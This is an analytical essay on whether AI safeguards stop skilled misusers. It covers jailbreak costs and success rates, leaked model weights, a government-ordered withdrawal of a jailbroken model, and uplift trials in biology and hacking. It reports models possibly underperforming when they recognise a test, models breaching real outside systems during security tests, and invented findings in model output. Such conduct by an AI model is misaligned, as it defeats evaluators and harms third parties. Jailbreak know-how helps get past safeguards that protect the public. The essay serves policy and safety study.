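Three million queries is a small share of a large provider's traffic. OpenAI reportedly handled more than two billion queries a day in 2025, so a campaign of that size spread over a month would be about one query in 20,000. Rescorla doubts that a provider can exclude all such traffic, especially if the people behind it try harder to hide. This is the base-rate problem again, but copying a model takes so many queries that a provider has a better chance of detecting it than of detecting a single dangerous question.

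These are accusations by competitors, and the accused are companies that want to sell AI, not criminals or spies. But some of them publish their models for anyone to download. If a company gets round the rules to copy skills from a hosted model and releases the result, every user of open-weight models benefits. Joe benefits in the same way when Jane, Schneier's expert, gives him her program.

### Taking the file

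Someone who steals a model file has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. The clearest public examples are leaks by people who already had permission to use the file. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted it on a public forum. A year later the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

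In both leaks, the person responsible had passed whatever checks there were, as a trained insider would, so neither leak required the skills of an intelligence service. A state service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. They do show that approving a user carries a lasting risk, because the developer cannot get the file back if that person turns out to be careless or changes sides.

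### Measured in hours

Developers and governments test the safeguards on hosted models by paying experts to defeat them. A method that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works for a wide range of harmful requests, so someone misusing the model has to find it only once.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and reports that an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for the newer one. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

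This is a large improvement, but the AI Security Institute explains that the comparison covered only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies says that getting biological help took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The institute also cautions that whether a model answers is an imperfect measure of risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. That is more reassuring about novices than about experts, who can spot many of the errors and understand the difficult parts.

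Companies seem to have strengthened their defences against hacking since then. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the same red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The tests may have differed, so the six-hour and seven-hour results are not strictly comparable.

Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle to a casual user, who could not do the work anyway, but a professional group can pay for it. At an assumed $200 an hour, it costs $1,400. That is slightly more than RAND's motivated amateur can spend on an operation, and about 0.14% of the $1 million available to a professional criminal group.

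How often the provider blocks the group's jailbreak matters more to the group than the initial $1,400. If the provider never notices the jailbreak, the group pays only once and can use the model as much as it likes. If the provider blocked the jailbreak every day, and each replacement took seven hours to find, the group would need roughly one full-time expert just to keep its access. Replacements might take less time because the expert has learned something, or more because the easy jailbreaks no longer work. Nobody has published figures that show which is true.

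Tests that count attempts also show that persistence helps attackers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be a little under 7%, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may close the account long before the fiftieth.

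The most impressive defensive result came two months later. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), outside testers and others spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break one of Anthropic's defences. They found no universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute developed a more powerful automated attack. The earlier testing therefore measured resistance only to the methods people had in January, and a later attacker with a better method would not have to repeat those 1,700 hours of work.

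### Measured in dollars

Some companies' safeguards are much easier to bypass than others'. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They built attacks mostly from methods that were already public, and asked for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

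They tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random, then 500 that experts had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 attempts designed by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

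Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. An expert-designed attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise made no measurable difference against the other two models. Their safeguards therefore did more than keep out people who lacked skill, at least against this set of methods.

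But a zero in a test like this doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. If one random combination in 1,000 were a universal jailbreak, 1,000 attempts would still have about a 37% chance of finding none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which are often more powerful and more expensive, and which a state service would try first. They describe their test as a minimum standard that a model can pass without being secure.

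The results also varied by subject. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found about as many as before, or more. Evidently, Grok's developer could close a gap when it concentrated on one. The AI Security Institute similarly attributes differences in the strength of safeguards across the industry mostly to "how much company effort and resource" went into them, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

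Timm and colleagues put the difference in cost between the weakest and strongest models at more than a hundredfold, and they warn that a misuser whom one model refuses can try others. A determined expert can look for the cheapest model that is good enough for the job. If Grok 4.5 is good enough, the price is about $58, however much Anthropic or OpenAI has spent on safeguards. That spending matters only for tasks that the weaker models and the open-weight ones cannot yet do.

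### Whom the defences are designed to stop

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling an AI model while people are using it, such as filtering its answers, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and suspending accounts. Ansari judges 13 of them adequate against a user with few resources, but only six against a user with moderate resources and three against the strongest users, such as an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network.

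The fall from 13 to 3 is what the hours and prices suggest, but it rests on Ansari's own judgements, not on measurement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 controls and agreed exactly on five, but those ratings covered how ready each control was for use, not how well it would withstand an attacker. Ansari also chose the harsher rating when in doubt, and some controls that are not "adequate" still help a little or have nothing to do with users. On the other hand, Ansari rated each control by the best version that any company offers, while an attacker can choose the company with the worst.

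All these ratings assume that the organisation running the model is honest and wants to stop misuse. If a hostile state runs the model itself, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 controls inadequate and none adequate. Anyone with an open-weight or stolen model and a large enough computer is in the same position.

AI companies have been fairly open about planning mainly for less skilled attackers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document explaining how a company intends to manage the dangers of its most capable models. Several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used a similar test, rating a model's danger "high" if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical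 weapons.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed attackers it did not expect to keep out. For models dangerous enough to need its third level of security, the company committed to protecting the model file from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. This commitment did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the list is evidence of what the company thought achievable in 2025, not of its present defences.

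Anthropic said it left out states because a model at that level should not add much to the harm they could already do. If that is true, it is a reasonable way to set priorities. The exclusion therefore depends on an estimate of marginal uplift, and would have to change as models improve.

The safeguards on answers have deliberate gaps too. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, help with some lower-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, including finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find. The company also considers it harmless to take malicious software apart and study it. A skilled attacker who is a customer can get this much help without a jailbreak.

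### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. The model's safeguards soon became the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone.

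Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened in between. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

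Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

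The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and could obey only by shutting out everyone. In the 1990s, sellers of encryption software similarly told the government that they could not verify who was buying over the internet. But they had already sent customers copies of the program, whereas Anthropic still had the model on its own computers and could withdraw it the same evening.

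The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls it narrow and describes the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model available for download, could write the same demonstration code. If these findings are right, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere.

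Government officials saw a larger danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government makes its own assessments of leading models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. An unnamed senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials at first gave no details and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

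Fox Business also reported that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but Anthropic flatly contradicts this. Anthropic has published the more detailed account, and the government has released little evidence, but the company had a lot of money at stake and chose which tests to describe. The outcome fits a narrow jailbreak somewhat better. The government let the same model return after about two and a half weeks, once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, which would be surprising if officials still thought its full abilities were easy to unlock.

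Anthropic made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 30 June, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 came back the next day.

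Even before the repair, Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. It calls this a safety margin, meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers is still making harmless requests, some way short of the dangerous ones. Anthropic believes that all the jailbreaks reported up to then got only that far. The new classifier inconveniences honest users by blocking even more innocent requests, including some routine programming, and passing them to an older model. An attacker can also use that older model, or a competitor's.

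Anthropic also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. The last two criteria mostly concern casual users. A jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks to find and great skill to use would score low on both, but a state service would have the skill and time needed. For determined experts, the first criterion matters most.

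*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, which is a form of verified access.

### Is it practical to stop a sophisticated user?

A few weeks after Fable 5 returned, Rescorla completed a draft guide for policymakers in which he concludes that safeguards do not stop professionals. He calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and expects the contest between the people who build them and the people who break them to continue for a long time, if it ever ends.

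Part of his argument is about how the models work. Harmful requests draw on the same abilities as legitimate ones, so the developer has to suppress something the model can already do. People can phrase a request in endless ways, which makes it hard to check against a rule. A model may also respond differently when asked the same question again, so passing a test does not guarantee how it will behave later.

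Rescorla argues that even perfect safeguards on hosted models would not stop sophisticated users, because they can switch to open-weight models, which are already good enough for many harmful purposes. New ways to remove a published model's safeguards may appear years later and will work on every copy. He concludes that well-funded attackers will be able to use AI even without special knowledge of it, and that restrictions can at most make them supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He therefore wants policymakers to concentrate on limiting the harm that follows misuse.

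People who build and test safeguards have a good reply to the first part. The time an expert needed rose from minutes to hours in six months. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in two of the four models they tested, so "modestly effective" is an average across companies whose safeguards differ widely. Anthropic fixed the gap in Fable 5 within weeks and could apply the fix to every user at once. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate attacks it missed at the time.

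Anthropic writes that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and that it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to detect them quickly. Anthropic and Rescorla therefore largely agree that a company cannot shut out every sophisticated user, but they differ over how much it helps to make jailbreaks more expensive.

The Fable 5 repair is also weaker evidence about experts than about other users. Amazon's researchers reported what they had found, so Anthropic knew exactly what to fix. An intelligence service would keep its own jailbreak private and use it sparingly, so Anthropic might not find it for a long time. Monitoring caught the group that attacked 30 organisations in 2025, but no one knows how many more discreet groups it has missed.

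The reply also does not address open-weight models. Better safeguards on Fable 5 do not restrict a model that somebody has already downloaded. They can limit access only to abilities that open-weight models and poorly defended hosted models lack, and those abilities change every few months. Rescorla's conclusion is therefore hard to dispute for fraud and routine hacking, where an ordinary model is often enough. It is weakest for tasks that only the newest and best-defended models can do, because an attacker then has to defeat the safeguards, steal the model or wait for a less protected model to catch up.

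## How much does AI add to what an expert can already do?

A safeguard that experts can get past is a small problem if AI adds little to what they could do without it. If experts gain more from AI than anybody else, safeguards that stop only amateurs miss the main danger. Roughly,

extra risk = chance that a misuser gets past the safeguards × what the AI then adds

The hours and dollars that testers spend on jailbreaks are evidence about the first factor. The second factor, marginal uplift, is harder to measure because it compares what people did with AI to what they would have done without it.

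### Uplift compared with what?

Researchers usually measure uplift with a trial in which they give an AI model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The result depends heavily on whom they test, what the group without the model can use, and which part of the task they set.

People are experts only in particular subjects, so a virologist may learn little virology from an AI model but a good deal of chemistry or engineering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring disciplines. If so, a trial that tests specialists only on their own subject will miss some of what they gain.

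How much a model appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using Beam, the company's new AI model, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to assess whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A new model could show no uplift by Reflection's standard and a great deal by Anthropic's, and both results would be correct. Reflection's standard suits a decision about one release, while Anthropic's is better for judging how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do, because a series of releases that each add almost nothing to the last can still add up to a lot.

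It also matters whether participants have to do the task or only describe it. Most trials about biological weapons end with a written plan that experts score, because letting participants carry out the plan would be dangerous and expensive.

### The bottleneck model

A simple model shows why a good plan may be worth very little. Suppose that a project succeeds only if every step succeeds, and that the steps are independent. The chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step:

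P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The table applies this to a novice and a specialist who each have to plan the work, obtain materials and do the laboratory work. All the percentages are invented.

| | Plan | Materials | Laboratory work | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Novice, AI helps with the plan | 95% | 20% | 1% | 0.19% |
| Novice, AI also helps in the laboratory | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0.38% |
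| Specialist without AI | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Specialist, AI helps with the plan | 95% | 50% | 40% | 19% |
| Specialist, AI also helps in the laboratory | 95% | 50% | 60% | 28.5% |

Help with planning adds little for the specialist, who could already plan. It multiplies the novice's chance of success by more than nine, but even a perfect plan and free materials could not raise that chance above 1%, because the novice would still almost always fail at the laboratory work. The specialist gains far more from help in the laboratory, where 60% of their attempts fail without it.

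Ratios can also be misleading in this example. With both kinds of help, the novice's chance rises 19-fold, while the specialist's rises by a little more than half. But the specialist gains 10.5 percentage points and the novice only 0.36, so AI adds as much expected misuse through one specialist as through about 29 novices. Novices therefore account for most of the added risk only if more than about 29 of them try for every specialist who does.

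If planning takes three months of an expert's year-long project, a model that planned instantly would still leave nine months of work. Real projects don't divide this neatly, because people repeat failed steps. A specialist may also attempt something much more harmful than a novice would.

### Novices in the laboratory

Early trials found that AI helped little. In 2024 RAND published a study of 15 teams that planned a biological attack on paper, some using a language model and the internet, others only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists a p-value of 0.64 for the result. If AI made no difference, about 64% of such studies would still show a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one RAND found. The models RAND tested are now long out of date, so the result is mainly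 of historical interest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test, a trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

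AI did not help more people complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Those who learned to keep cells alive also did so about six days sooner with AI.

This is what the bottleneck model predicts when AI helps with the early steps but something else holds people up later, though too few people finished for the result to be proof. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range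 ran from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

One likely bottleneck is tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo's biologists also lacked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. In one case, a model recommended the wrong materials for a task, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

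A better model would do little for a novice's poor laboratory skills, but it could stop giving bad advice without anyone noticing until somebody repeats the trial. Correct advice would not guarantee success, since the novice still has to carry it out. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that even this obstacle is overrated, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons is evidence against that view, though it is one case from more than 30 years ago.

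On tasks that people can do at a computer, AI already helps novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight collections of difficult biology questions and exercises. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four collections that experts had attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

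### Scientists with a model

Fewer trials have tested experts. In early 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group a version of GPT-4. Biologists with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the model is obsolete, but the study is useful because it is one of the few to give both groups the same kind of task.

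Anthropic's results with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, point the other way, at least in ratios. People without relevant expertise scored 2.53 times as high with the model as without it when they planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that experts who wrote a laboratory procedure in a separate trial scored 1.82 times as high with the model. The tasks differed, and people who start with low scores have more room to multiply them, so the two figures do not show that novices gained more in a way that matters for risk.

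In April 2026 Anthropic reported a later version of the experts' trial, which shows more clearly what the gains consist of. It asked biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons work to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, and six had only the internet. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

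The biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 fatal errors, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. Earlier groups with older models averaged 5.6 and 6.6. But even the best procedure contained two fatal errors, and all but two participants made at least four.

Somebody who cannot spot the errors in an AI's output will fail whether there are two or ten, while a specialist may only need to correct two. This is a good reason to expect AI to help experts more than the average score suggests, and later tests support it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes mistakes that users carried forward unless they knew how to challenge the model.

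Anthropic also asks specialists in weapons defence, virology and related fields to rate how much its models help, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, which means it saved experts a meaningful amount of time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 also gave it a median of 2. Of the three chemists, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0. No expert has given any of these models a 4.

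Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field.

#### Generalists against specialists

In June 2026 Anthropic reported on an exercise with a harmless subject, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a strategy with Claude Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

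When Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were the specialists'. With five or six teams, one talented person can change the ranking. The two exercises suggest that AI can close most of the gap between a good biologist and a specialist on a written task. They provide no evidence about people with no training in biology, because every "generalist" had a doctorate.

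Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. This figure is a guess, because no team did the work without AI. Even if it is right, the bottleneck model implies a smaller gain for a well-staffed programme's project as a whole. If planning of this kind made up a quarter of the project, cutting it from 72.5 days to two would shorten the whole project by about 24%.

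None of these tests with scientists continued into a laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs would work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that Anthropic is the only company running expert trials, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. It adds that a model might perform below its real ability if it recognises a test. That might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than the model before it.

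The trials also study individuals or very small teams, not organisations such as state programmes or large criminal groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers need to understand uplift in organisations as well. An organisation can put a specialist on each step and have colleagues check the model's output for errors, so it may get more out of the same model than anyone in these trials did.

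### Hacking

Nearly every step of breaking into a computer network happens on a computer and requires no cells, chemicals or manual skill, so a model can carry out the steps itself as well as give advice about them.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In the best-known estimate of AI's contribution, the company said the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. If Claude had also saved that share of working hours, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations.

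That estimate is probably too generous. The model's output sometimes included exaggerated or invented findings, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check it. The steps people kept for themselves may also have needed the scarcest skill. The estimate comes from one company's account of one group, and nobody ran the same campaign without AI for comparison.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models were carrying out a test exercise, not a criminal's instructions, but they evidently could complete an intrusion against a real target. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as the most capable at hacking of any model it had released by September.

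Scores for a model working alone indicate what a skilled operator could delegate, but not how much more the operator would achieve with its help. Researchers could measure that by giving experienced security testers the same practice network with and without AI, and recording how many hours they took and how often defenders noticed them. Evidence about novices is no substitute. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, followed a single IT professional who was new to hacking competitions, and suggests that AI may shorten the early stages of learning to hack.

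A rise in AI-assisted attacks, such as the one Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026, could come from new attackers, from established groups working faster, or from both. To tell which, investigators would need to know who carried out the attacks and what those people could do before they used AI.

### Why companies set separate thresholds

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons distinguish novices from experts.

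Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company treats its recent models as having crossed this threshold, although it says this is hard to judge with confidence. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly has a "high" level for novices and known threats, and a "critical" level that includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

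There are sensible reasons to set separate thresholds for novices and experts. Many more people have a science degree than can design a new weapon, so even slight help to each novice could matter. Experts can already make many of the known weapons, so the greater worry is that AI would help them make something worse. Anthropic also reasoned that a threshold for experts would be meaningless if any model useful enough to cross the novice threshold crossed it too.

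However, it is difficult to define what counts as helping an expert, and Anthropic changed its definition in 2026. In April the CB-2 threshold still covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that many existing models already met this description if it was read very literally, because they make experts more productive in general. By June the threshold required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, meaning that a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

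The new wording is clearer, but it leaves out an important kind of uplift. A model that makes an existing team of specialists twice as productive doesn't replace any of them, so it may not cross the threshold however much it helps. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

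In the same document, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state could have a "significant chance" of obtaining the model's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the model file. So for the strongest attackers, neither factor in the formula for extra risk is close to zero. Anthropic still rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, partly because it did not think states were giving priority to such attempts. That part of the rating depends on states' motives, which can change much faster than safeguards.

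Anthropic did not treat the threshold as a sharp cutoff. It added filters to Fable 5, the public version, to restrict help with both advanced biological research and known weapons, and planned to give vetted users access to the unrestricted abilities.

### More capable people, or more capable experts?

According to one view, AI mainly increases the number of people who can do serious harm. The best evidence for this is Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices outscored experts on several sets of questions. RAND adds that specialised software for biological design has generally required expertise to operate, and that AI agents may reduce this need. If this view is right, the gap between novices and experts should shrink when both have AI, and investigators should increasingly find attackers with no relevant training. Safeguards that stop novices would then prevent most of the added harm,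 even if every expert got past them.

The other view is that AI mainly multiplies what capable people can already do. Its supporters can point to the novices who got further in the laboratory with AI but didn't finish more often, and to Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, in which chemists with more expertise got more from the model. If they are right, familiar groups will mount more operations, work faster and move into neighbouring fields, while few newcomers will succeed at anything difficult. Safeguards aimed at novices would then not prevent most of the added harm.

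For biological weapons, the evidence so far fits the second view somewhat better, because novices still struggle with the physical work and with the models' mistakes. But part of the novices' disadvantage may be temporary. If experts benefit more from AI mainly because they can catch its errors, their advantage will shrink as models make fewer errors. The physical work will remain an obstacle for longer. Hacking involves little physical work, so a model that can run most of an operation for a skilled group could eventually do the same for an unskilled one.

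The people who need the least help from AI will probably become dangerous first. Someone who can already do four steps out of five needs AI only for the fifth, whereas a novice needs help with all of them. The first description fits a trained scientist or engineer from a neighbouring field better than a complete beginner or a world-leading specialist. Thresholds defined in terms of beginners and specialists could easily miss such a person. A filter could too, because it is normal for scientists to use AI to learn about neighbouring fields.

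## What does restriction achieve if it cannot stop determined experts?

Determined experts can get capable AI despite restrictions, and in fields such as hacking it probably helps them a good deal. Restricting access may still prevent a lot of harm, depending on how much of the total harm these experts would cause.

Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a capability if it were freely available, 950 of them casual users and 50 determined experts, and that a control stops 90% of the casual users but only 10% of the experts. If each casual user would do one unit of harm and each expert 20, the control prevents 955 units out of 1,950, or 49%. If each expert would do 1,000 units, it prevents only about 11%. Nobody knows these numbers for AI, but petty fraud probably resembles the first case and an attack on a power grid the second. Preventing even 11% of the harm may be worthwhile when the total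 is very large.

Restriction can reduce harm in four ways. It can leave fewer people able to misuse a capability, make misuse harder for those who still can, give the authorities more chances to notice them, and delay the capability's spread to everyone. The first effect mostly concerns casual users, but the other three can affect experts too.

### Costs and traces

A criminal group with $1 million can afford 20 operations at $50,000 each. If getting past a control adds $10,000 to each operation, the group can afford only 16. It still gets past the control every time, but it does a fifth less harm. The control reduces harm in this way only if money limits the number of operations, which is less likely for a state service.

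The extra steps that restriction forces on experts also leave traces. If a group has to buy six accounts and each purchase has a 5% chance of exposing it, the group has about a 26% chance of being exposed at least once. A. Q. Khan's customers ran into this problem when they shopped for centrifuge parts whose sales intelligence agencies were watching for.

Restriction can also make misuse harder to see, because a professional who tires of refusals may move to an open-weight model that no provider monitors. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this switch became practical in June 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model close to the best available. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell stolen passwords. A provider might therefore learn more about a few customers by watching them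 than by refusing them, though it would have to be confident of stepping in before they did any damage.

### Do blocked people switch to something else?

All these benefits shrink if people respond to a restriction by doing similar harm in another way. The best-known evidence of such substitution comes from airport screening. In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons, and attempts to hijack American airliners fell from about 30 in 1972 to at most a handful in 1973.

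*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what terrorists did when security measures made one kind of attack harder. It estimated the effects of six policies from quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents between 1968 and 1988. Its statistical model predicted the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, so it could detect when a fall in one kind accompanied a rise in another. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger security at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

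It is hard to credit metal detectors with the whole fall in hijackings, because at about the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which closed the most popular destination. Counting incidents also gives the kidnapping of one businessman the same weight as the hijacking of an aircraft with 100 passengers, so total harm may have fallen further than the number of attacks suggests.

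Many American hijackers of the period were individuals who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Screening seems to have stopped most of them, because few had a second plan. Terrorist organisations did, and Enders and Sandler found that they switched to other kinds of attack.

The evidence from ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in a particular situation, for instance by improving locks, lighting or surveillance. These evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. It had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime that the project had not targeted fell, perhaps because offenders were unsure how far the new measures reached. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare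 the crime prevented with the crime that moved nearby, and where crime did move, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it does not mean that a quarter of blocked offenders committed crimes elsewhere. Evaluators may also miss some displacement, because a burglar who switches to fraud in another city will not appear in the crime figures for the next street.

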